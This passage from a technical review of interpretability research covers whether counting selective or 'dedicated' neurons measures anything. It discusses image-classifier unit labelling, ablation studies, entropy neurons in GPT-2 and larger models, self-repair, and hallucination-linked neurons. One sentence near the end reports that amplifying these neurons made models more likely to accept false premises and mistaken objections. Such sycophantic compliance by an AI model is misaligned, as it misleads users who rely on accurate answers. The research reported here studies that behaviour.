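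Bau and colleagues accepted that the cut-off changes how many units pass, but found that changing it left the ranking of networks stable. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which labels units in chest X-ray networks, likewise defends its counts as a way to compare models.

One such comparison is the best evidence here for counting units. Bau and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise human actions from the activity of the last convolutional layer in many networks, which had not learned this task themselves. Layers with detectors for more kinds of object tended to give higher accuracy. But the most accurate layer came from a network trained on objects, and that network had fewer object detectors than one of the same design trained on scenes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) also pointed out, in *On the importance of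 single directions for generalization*, that the networks differed in depand total number of units, so larger networks could have had both more detectors and better performance without one causing the other.

### Changing the count but not the performance

Bau and colleagues also showed that the count can fall without any change in performance. They randomly rotated the coordinates of a 256-unit layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can still classify every image as before. The drop is good evidence that training aligns concepts with individual units more than chance would, but the network's accuracy doesn't depend on that alignment.

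Two changes to the network moved the number of detectors and accuracy in opposite directions. Tripling the layer to 768 units produced many more detectors, but accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

The count also depends on what researchers treat as a unit. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies the same 0.04 cut-off to 512 learned directions, each a combination of units, in the network ResNet18. The 407 directions that passed cover 269 concepts, many of which a count of single units could miss.

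Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, varied the cut-off for labelling a unit. Their method used a second model, trained on images and text, to score how well a word fits the images that activate a unit. As they raised the cut-off, the share of labelled units in the same ResNet18 fell, until some layers had none. At most cut-offs, they could still conclude that later layers had more units for objects and scenes. This partly supports the argument that counts are useful for comparisons, but two layers with no labelled units can't be compared this way.

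They also trained networks with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded covering a wide range of concepts. The table shows the number of labelled units in the second-to-last layer and their share of the layer's total, which is 512 units in ResNet18 and 2,048 in ResNet50.

| Network and training | Labelled units | Share of layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 106 | 21% | 47.5% |
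| ResNet18, extra term | 148 | 29% | 48.3% |
| ResNet50, ordinary | 544 | 27% | 49.1% |
| ResNet50, extra term | 361 | 18% | 49.3% |

The extra term raised the unit count by 39% in one network, where accuracy rose slightly, and lowered it by 34% in the other, where accuracy hardly changed. Most of the fivefold difference between the two ordinary networks comes from the size of the layer.

A network can gain labelled units even without useful training. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues trained a network, used the trained network to choose which weights to remove, and then reset the remaining weights to their random starting values. The number of labelled units rose as they removed more weights, mainly because more units matched simple concepts such as colours.

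### Removing selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether specialised units matter more to a network than other units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activity for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that is active only for dogs scores 1.

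They then set units to zero, one at a time, and measured how much worse the network performed on new images. In a small network that read handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs), removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

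Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on data in which some or all of the labels had been shuffled. Networks have to memorise shuffled labels because there is no pattern to learn. All the networks reached almost perfect accuracy on their training images. But when the researchers deleted units at random, the memorising networks generally failed after fewer deletions. They were also more sensitive to noise added to every unit. So networks with the same number of units and the same initial accuracy can differ greatly in how well they resist damage.

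The difference also appeared among networks trained on correct labels. Of 200 networks with the same design and the same training photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

Dropout switches off random units during training. Memorising networks trained with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout withstood the loss of about that share of their units, but their performance fell quickly when more were removed. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network could survive dropout by making just enough copies of its information. Such copies would provide real redundancy, but only against as much damage as occurred in training. The experiment did not look for these copies.

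Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing more selective units did more damage to specific classes but less damage overall.

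With 365 classes, the worst-hit class may look bad partly by chance. To check this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in the layer's activity, which damaged individual classes less than removing units did. They then removed the most important units for each class one after another. Losing five reduced accuracy for the class by about 28 points on average, and losing ten reduced it by more than 40, whereas losing ten random units made almost no difference. So each class depended on particular units, and the network had too few spare units to replace them.

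Both results are probably right, and together they show that a confidence unit should be tested by removing it and measuring whether the model gets worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its answers may stay as accurate as before, just as rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex still chose well.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a unit shows only how much a finished network depends on it. A network might have learned to do without selective units if training had discouraged them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

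loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Twenty networks were trained at each setting. In ResNet18 networks that classified Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. In ResNet20, selectivity fell by a factor of about 20, while accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

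Rewarding selectivity did harm. Even the smallest reward they tried significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest brought it down to about 25%.

The penalised networks might have kept their selectivity in combinations of units, where the penalty would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. Near the output, then, the networks may have moved some class information from single units into a distributed code. If so, they could still work well without dedicated units, but the claim that they worked without any selectivity is weaker.

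### Damaged images and deliberate attacks

Using the same method, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* that the relationship between selectivity and robustness depends on the threat. Networks with less selective units did better on images with ordinary corruption, by as much as 4 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet. They did worse on images with adversarial changes, which are small alterations that an attacker calculates to make the network fail.

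Even the link with adversarial robustness did not hold everywhere. Khan and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet18 with one trained on adversarial images. In its second-to-last layer, the ordinary network had 15 labelled units for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats, while the adversarially trained one had 1, 3 and 3. Yet under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to almost zero, while the other's was 50%. The number of dog units was therefore a misleading guide to which network was more robust at recognising dogs.

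The adversarially trained network had more units for colours, 30 compared with 2, and Khan and colleagues suggest that colours are harder for an attacker to disturb. The network was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 83% compared with 94%.

### Better labels and worse answers

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to make the labels more accurate by letting them combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Network Dissection's method had labelled one ResNet18 unit "bullring", but the longer label showed that the unit responded to many sports fields, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, though not to football fields. The longer label raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

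With single-concept labels, the average IoU in that layer was 0.059, so a modest change in the 0.04 cut-off could probably add or remove many detectors. Labels of up to ten concepts raised the average to 0.099. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their longer labels by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated things.

They then asked whether a network is more accurate when its well-explained units are active. For each unit, they compared the IoU of its best label with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. In the image classifier, the correlation was 0.31.

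They repeated the analysis on a natural-language inference model, a text classifier that decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was −0.60, so the network tended to be less accurate when its best-explained units were active. Many of these units followed crude rules. One became active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". That rule works on many pairs in the training data, but a second sentence about "a person" may be consistent with the first.

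Both correlations compare units within a single network, so they don't show whether networks with more interpretable units are more or less accurate. They do show that a unit with a clear label can encode a bad shortcut. Similarly, a unit labelled "low confidence" could respond only to long questions, if long questions were harder in the data.

### Single-concept units in a model of tables

Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for dedicated units in TabPFN, a newer kind of network that makes predictions from tables. "Grandmother cell" is an old neuroscience term for a neuron that responds to only one concept. The tables described emergency patients, the concepts were diagnosis categories, and the model had to predict outcomes such as death in hospital.

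For each concept, the researchers ranked the model's 2,304 neurons by how much information their activity carried about it. A neuron's score for the concept is −log p, where p is the share of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for the concept is this score divided by the sum of its scores for all the concepts, which approaches 1 if the neuron stands out for only that concept.

The model predicted the outcomes well, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.88, but most of its neurons neither stood out nor were selective. The most selective neuron, which responded to congenital conditions, had a selectivity of 0.73. The best neuron was statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells.

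They also caution that shorter lists of concepts tend to give higher selectivity. According to the formula for their significance test, if neurons had no real preferences, a selectivity cut-off of 0.5 would still label about 720 of the 2,304 neurons if the list had five concepts, and almost certainly none if it had twenty. A researcher who tests neurons for confidence and only a few other variables could easily find many that look dedicated.

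### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, offers the strongest recent defence of reading neurons directly. Wilam accepts that earlier lists of neurons had no clear unit of measurement and often changed from one study to the next, and tries to fix both problems. Wilam tests the approach on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, using elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, as the concepts.

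The method starts by specifying its stimuli. A program generates random prompts, sampling names, length and surrounding code at the rates found in a large collection of real Python. One set of prompts contains real "for" loops. A second contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. A third contains ordinary code, to measure how much each neuron's activity normally varies.

A neuron's entry in the profile is its average activity on the first set minus its average on the second, divided by its usual standard deviation. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's average activity is two standard deviations higher for the loop than for the word alone. Wilam then draws all the "for" prompts a second time and calculates a second profile. The difference between the two profiles gives a noise level for judging any other difference.

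Nine checks test the procedure. Two are strict conditions: if researchers shuffle the labels of the first two sets, or compare two halves of the same set, the false profile this produces must be clearly smaller than the real one. All 31 elements that Wilam tested this way passed, typically by a factor of more than ten. The other seven checks measure limits on what one can conclude. In one, changing the mix of surrounding code typically moved a profile by 2.34 times the noise level, so comparisons are safe only between profiles from the same mix.

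Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries the carriers of a concept. Every concept therefore has 7,373 carriers out of 147,456 neurons, so the count can't measure anything. Even a model with random weights has 7,373 carriers for the "for" loop. The carriers aren't dedicated units either, because Wilam analysed 169 elements of Python and the average neuron is a carrier for about eight of them.

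An alternative to counting carriers is to test whether the method finds the same ones with two different draws of prompts. In an untrained model, the two sets of carriers typically overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets. At the first saved stage of training, the overlap was 84%.

For the 16 elements where the test was possible, Wilam compared removing the carriers with removing the same number of random neurons. Early in training, removing the carriers typically raised the model's prediction error by 0.06 more. By the end of the main training run, the difference was 0.40, which corresponds to dividing the probability of the correct next token by about 1.5. The number of carriers was the same at both stages, but the model depended on them much more at the end.

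This method could support claims about confidence that a unit count alone cannot. Suppose the units that carry confidence for geography questions overlap by 50% with those for medicine questions. If the units found from two samples of geography questions overlap by 85%, and random sets of units overlap by 5%, the 50% would be good evidence that the signal partly transfers between subjects. Removing the shared units would then test whether the model uses them, provided that the researchers measured its confidence as well as its answers.

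Wilam has tried the method on only one model and one programming language, and confidence would be harder to study than Python. A parser can identify a "for" loop without running the model, so Wilam could choose the stimuli in advance, but researchers have to run a model to find out which questions it answers correctly. Those questions will also tend to be easier, shorter or about more familiar subjects than the ones it gets wrong. Researchers would have to match the two sets in all these respects before they could attribute the difference between them to confidence.

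## Entropy neurons: a few units that adjust a language model's output confidence

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, a small group in a model's last layer that makes its predictions more or less spread out. They searched the model's stored weights, which stay the same whatever the model reads, so they avoided the problem of matching right and wrong answers. Two earlier teams had noticed such neurons but hadn't worked out how they act. Entropy neurons are probably the clearest case of specialised confidence units in a language model, as long as "confidence" means output uncertainty.

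### How a neuron can shrink every logit

For each token it reads, a language model builds up a list of numbers, which we can call its activity vector. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, the list has 768 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the list. A neuron in the last layer adds its fixed output weights multiplied by its current activity.

The model then turns the vector into a prediction in three steps. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides them by their standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the vector. The output matrix converts the result into one score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens the model can produce. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total to give probabilities.

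In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix amplifies some directions in the 768-dimensional space far more than others. The amplification drops almost to zero for the last dozen or so directions, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space. A neuron that adds activity in these directions has hardly any direct effect on the logits, but it makes the vector longer. Layer normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together.

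Suppose the vector has a length of 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, in one of the nearly ignored directions. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so every logit is about half what it would have been. If only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", the prediction might change like this.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
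|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| sofa | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| roof | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits, but "mat" is still the most likely token. A neuron that becomes less active in such a direction makes the prediction sharper.

Such neurons could be useful because training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "mat", halving the logits raises the penalty from 0.14 to 0.41. If it is "roof", the penalty falls from 4.14 to 2.41. Flattening the prediction therefore raises the penalty slightly when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. If the next word were always either "mat" or "roof", halving the logits would lower the average penalty once "roof" came up more than about 13% of the time.

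### Finding the neurons

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights but low variance in their effect across the logits, after adjusting for the size of the weights. A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount has zero variance and doesn't change the probabilities, so a neuron with very low variance should have little direct effect on them. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that did nothing useful should have lost them. Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons affect the prediction in some other way.

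They selected six of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and compared them with 100 random neurons from the model. To measure each neuron's total effect, they fixed it at its average activity and recorded how much the prediction error changed, in either direction, over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated this while holding the divisor in the final normalisation at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. For example, if fixing a neuron changes the error by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 when the divisor is also held fixed, 80% of the neuron's effect passes through normalisation.

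The direct effect of the six entropy neurons was much smaller than their total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it, while the two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons. All six entropy neurons also wrote almost entirely in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

The study covered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. The mechanism is therefore common, but in some models these neurons act mostly through a different one.

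In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test by removing normalisation altogether from GPT-2 models. They replaced each normalisation step with division by a constant, one step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. In GPT-2 Medium, the top three entropy neurons, identified from the weights, were the same before and after the change. Fixing any of the three at its average activity increased the original model's prediction error but made no difference to the altered model. Extra training without the replacements also weakened the neurons' effect but didn't eliminate it.

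This is excellent evidence for the mechanism, but it also shows that counting entropy neurons by their weights can mislead. Both models have three by that count, though in one model those three have no effect.

### Neurons for common and rare words

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group, which they named token frequency neurons. Without any context, a model can still base its predictions on how common each token is, giving more probability to "the" than to "thermostat". In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, they confirmed that predictions with higher entropy tend to be closer to these token frequencies. A neuron can therefore lower confidence by pushing the model's predictions towards the token frequencies.

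To find token frequency neurons, researchers ablated each neuron in the last layer, then undid only the part of the change that raised or lowered logits in line with the logarithm of each token's frequency. If this removed most of the ablation's effect, the neuron had been acting through token frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons change the logits directly, and by different amounts for common and rare tokens.

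One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer, unexpectedly brings the prediction closer to the plain token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. If "the" made up 5% of the text and the model gave it an average probability of 8%, moving closer to the true frequency would mean lowering that probability.

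### Repeated text

Models become very confident when a passage repeats, because they can copy the continuation from the first occurrence. They do this with induction heads, which are a type of attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each twice in a row. During the second copy, both entropy and prediction error fell sharply, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activity substantially. The researchers then capped each neuron's activity at its average from the first copy. For neuron 2378, this reduced entropy by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. In natural text with short repeated phrases, the same intervention reduced entropy by up to 20%.

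Neuron 2378 has a similar role in ordinary text. In one example, the model wrongly but confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", as if completing "mesotherapy". The neuron activated and reduced the penalty for the mistake. Across many tokens, it slightly increased the penalty on correct predictions and prevented some very large penalties on wrong ones.

The neuron's activity during repetition depends largely on one induction head. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled that head, the neuron's average activity fell from about 9 to about 4. When they fixed the head's output at its average during repetition, which removes information about the particular tokens, the activity fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

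The six entropy neurons behave differently during repetition. Two of them slightly lowered the entropy, while neuron 2378 raised it. Neuron 2870 was strongly active only for the first few repeated tokens, when copying is riskier. For example, if a text mentions "Mr. Smith", a later "Mr." may introduce someone else. The six neurons should not be counted as six backups for the same function, since the other five did not compensate when the researchers restrained 2378.

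A neuron's effect can also reverse between contexts. Neuron 417 in Pythia lowers the model's confidence on ordinary text but raises it on repeated passages, where restraining the neuron increased the entropy of the model's output.

### Newer models and a second route

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in five models, including GPT-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They selected between 0.7 and 2 of every thousand neurons in the last layer, or about 6 neurons in GPT-2 and 10 in Llama-3-8B. These numbers are low partly because they aimed to pick the fewest neurons with strong characteristics.

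They also had to change the selection rule. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that add most of their activity in the nearly ignored directions have smaller output weights than other neurons, so requiring large weights would have excluded many of them. Instead, they selected neurons using the low variance and the share of a neuron's weights in those directions.

Researchers gave the models false statements, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and had them complete the same sentence. A model could copy the false answer, use what it had learned in training, or give some other answer. Ablating the 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 changed the source of 1.0% of its answers, a larger share than for 99% of the random sets of 12 neurons. The result was weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where ablating the entropy neurons had a larger effect than ablating 91% and 92.5% of the random sets.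 In most of the models, the ablation made copying more common. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source became copies of the false statement, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

These changes are small, but they imply that the ablated neurons also have some direct effect on the ranking of tokens. Tighidet and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely token. Scaling all the logits up or down together never changes which token is most likely, so neurons that only did this could not have changed any answer.

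The effect of ablation depended heavily on the value at which the neurons were fixed. Fixing the neurons in Llama-3-8B at their average activity changed the source of 0.5% of answers. Fixing the same neurons at a value three standard deviations higher, or at the highest value observed if that was lower, changed 99.5%. In GPT-2, fixing them at their average changed 0.3% of answers, while fixing them at their most common value changed 93.8%. The number of neurons was the same each time, so a claim that "ten neurons control" some behaviour means little unless it includes the value at which the researchers fixed them.

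Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, offers a likely explanation for the direct effect. Xu studied the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least, in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Replacing a model's activity in these directions with its average moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average, even with the normalisation's divisor held fixed.

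This can happen because almost all tokens in the vocabulary are implausible in any given context, so changes to their logits hardly matter. After "She poured the milk into the", the model may give "cup" and "glass" nearly equal logits, and a tiny change in the difference between them can reverse their order. Xu found that the differences between leading candidates lie disproportionately in the least amplified directions. A tenth of the documents account for most of the extra prediction error.

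Xu tested directions rather than entropy neurons, and the 5% set is wider than the 1–2% the other teams mostly used. The results still suggest that the term "null space" is misleading. An entropy neuron can change a model's confidence through normalisation and, when two tokens are almost tied, may also help determine which one ranks higher.

### What a handful of neurons controls

Entropy neurons show that a few units can perform an important function. One neuron in GPT-2 Small can account for most of the spread in the model's predictions on repeated text. It has this influence because it sits just before the final normalisation, where lengthening one vector rescales more than 50,000 logits.

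Entropy neurons, which are in the last layer, are unlikely to be the only source of calibration. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 Medium, which disables these neurons, the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. They think this change is too large for the disabled neurons alone to explain. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) also cites evidence that calibration changes from layer to layer, with a correction in the late layers on multiple-choice tests.

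The number of entropy neurons also doesn't explain differences between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and often changes how confident it is. In each model, it selects the ten lowest-variance neurons from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, so the count is ten by design. In five comparisons across the Llama and Mistral families, eight to ten of these neurons were the same before and after post-training, and weight statistics barely changed. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

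That conclusion is a little too strong, because the comparison covers only the neurons' output weights, and earlier layers could make the same ten neurons more or less active after post-training. The selection rule is also questionable for the Llama-3.1-8B models in the study, since Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons in the closely related Llama-3-8B have relatively small weights. The two teams each selected about ten neurons and may have selected different kinds.

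These neurons also have a more basic limit as evidence about confidence, because they control output uncertainty rather than knowledge of whether an answer is right. In the earlier example, where a model gives Sydney 95% and Canberra 5% as the capital of Australia, halving the logits would change the probabilities to 81% and 19%. The model would still answer "Sydney", and the halving would work the same way if Sydney were correct.

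If an entropy neuron halved the logits equally on every question with two possible answers, calibration could improve a great deal, but the AUROC would stay the same because the questions would still be ranked in the same order of confidence. To improve the AUROC, the neuron would have to be more active when the model is likely to be wrong. Neuron 2378 responds to one situation in which overconfidence is harmful, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test whether entropy neurons separate right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* treats their work as evidence about how a model calibrates its output, not about how it forms its confidence in an answer.

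Whether researchers find these neurons also depends on how they search. Neuron 2378 might well fail a tuning test, which would compare its activity before right and wrong answers, because repeated text activates the neuron and is also easy to predict. An automatic description based on the text that activates the neuron would probably call it a "repetition" neuron. Direct logit attribution, a common technique that multiplies a neuron's output by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes, would show almost nothing. Stolfo and colleagues found the neurons' role only by accounting for the effect of normalisation.

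It is hard to say whether entropy neurons are dedicated units, because their effect on the output is fairly specialised but their activity depends on repetition and probably on many other things.

### When other components compensate

Much of the evidence about entropy neurons comes from ablation, which can understate a unit's role if other parts of the model compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer in a language model was ablated, another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which had not been trained to cope with missing units. The paper also found that late layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely token. A count of entropy neurons would miss this other way of moderating predictions.

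Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation, or self-repair, for individual attention heads. They compared how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct token with how far that logit falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on general text. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss, and it varied greatly from token to token.

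When an attention head's output is removed, part of the model's compensation comes from the same normalisation step that entropy neurons use. The removal usually makes the activity vector shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5. If the remaining 14.5 grows by 2%, the result is 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21, and the change in scale has offset more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

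Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

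Such neurons are difficult to count because different ones compensate on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of tokens. A count based on one set of prompts would miss many neurons that compensate on other prompts.

Spare capacity can also be in components that a count of dedicated units would leave out. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 Small after the ablation of three heads that copy a name from earlier in a sentence. Two later heads that normally suppress copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair, because they suppressed the name less once the three heads were gone.

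The same could happen with confidence. If ablating a model's 20 labelled confidence neurons in a middle layer changes little, later components may have compensated, and those components might not have tracked confidence before the ablation. Counting only the 20 neurons would then understate the model's spare capacity, and the ablation result would understate what those neurons normally do. Researchers could check this by recording which later components change their activity after the ablation, then ablating those as well.

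Entropy neurons in the last layer are a simpler case because only the final normalisation comes after them, so no later neurons can compensate for them. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation's divisor fixed during ablations to avoid the self-repair that normalisation causes. That is sensible for most components, but for an entropy neuron it would remove most of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

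## Hallucination-associated neurons: few units and an unstable list

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons by searching a model's weights, without checking whether its answers were right. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes a model's false answers from its true ones. They named these neurons after "hallucinations", which are fluent but false statements by a language model. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to classify between 70% and 84% of answers to trivia questions correctly, so together these neurons carry a confidence signal.

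### How Gao and colleagues selected the neurons

The researchers took questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and had the model answer each one ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. This removes lucky guesses, but also the questions the model gets right only sometimes, where a good confidence signal would be most useful. GPT-4o then marked the tokens containing the answer itself, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

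Each neuron adds a vector to the model's activity. Gao and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution at a token as the length of this vector divided by the length of the whole layer's output. If the neuron's vector has length 0.2 and the layer's output has length 10, the contribution is 0.02. They averaged the contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens in the response.

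They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that converts its weighted sum into a probability. It had to pick out the answer tokens of wrong responses. The answer tokens of right responses, and the other tokens of both, served as counterexamples, which discourages the probe from selecting neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence. With one weight θ for each of the D neurons, the fit minimises

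classification error + λ · (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_D|).

The second term is an L1 penalty. It keeps a neuron's weight at exactly zero unless moving the weight slightly away from zero would reduce the classification error by more than it increases the penalty. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and only 2,000 answers, most weights stay at zero. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so the more they contribute, the more likely the probe is to predict a hallucination.

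### The strength of the penalty

The number of neurons on the list depends heavily on λ. In the simplest case, a linear fit to uncorrelated neurons, the penalty shrinks every weight by λ and sets any weight smaller than λ to zero. Suppose ten neurons would have weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 without the penalty. Nine of them remain if λ is 0.15, five if it is 0.55 and two if it is 0.85.

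Gao and colleagues chose the penalty by grid search, trying a series of values and keeping the one that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This criterion suits a search for neurons that one can alter without breaking the model, but it makes the count depend partly on the analysts' goals. Someone who cared only about detection might have settled on a longer or shorter list.

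The count also depends on how many answers the team labels. The classification error is a sum over examples, so doubling their number by adding similar ones has the same effect as halving λ. Other methods also depend on a chosen cut-off, as the labelling of units in image classifiers does. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons associated with truthful answers, says that its threshold needs manual tuning because attribution scores vary in scale from model to model.

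Such choices can greatly change how many neurons are selected. In Gemma-3-4B, Gao and colleagues selected 0.10 per thousand neurons, or about 35. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) selected nine from the same model. They used the same questions and the same measure of contribution, but a fixed penalty and a different way of labelling the answers.

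### Share, number and accuracy in six models

Gao and colleagues tested each probe on single answers, half of them right and half wrong, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The neuron counts below are approximate, calculated by multiplying the reported shares by each model's published layer sizes.

| Model | H-Neurons per thousand | Approximate number | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy with random neurons |
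|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 161 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 240 | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 35 | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 9 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 13 | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 23 | 82.7% | 68.4% |

The rank correlation with accuracy is −0.06 for the share of neurons, which is practically no relationship, and 0.54 for the number of neurons. Neither figure is strong evidence for or against counting, because with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The second figure is also imprecise because the reported shares are rounded, so a share of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Depending on the unrounded shares, the correlation could be between 0.37 and 0.71.

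The correlation between share and accuracy also depends on the test. On biomedical questions, it is 0.46 rather than −0.06. Model size also complicates the comparison. A model's total number of neurons has a rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy on TriviaQA, higher than either measure of H-Neurons. Larger models may simply have clearer signals and more neurons to choose from. In Llama-3.3-70B, about 23 random neurons did almost as well as the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

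Gao and colleagues also changed the activity of the H-Neurons while the models were running. Amplifying it generally made the models more likely to go along with false premises and mistaken objections, and reducing it had the opposite effect, so these neurons may have as much to do with compliance as with confidence.

### Why the penalty picks one of a pair

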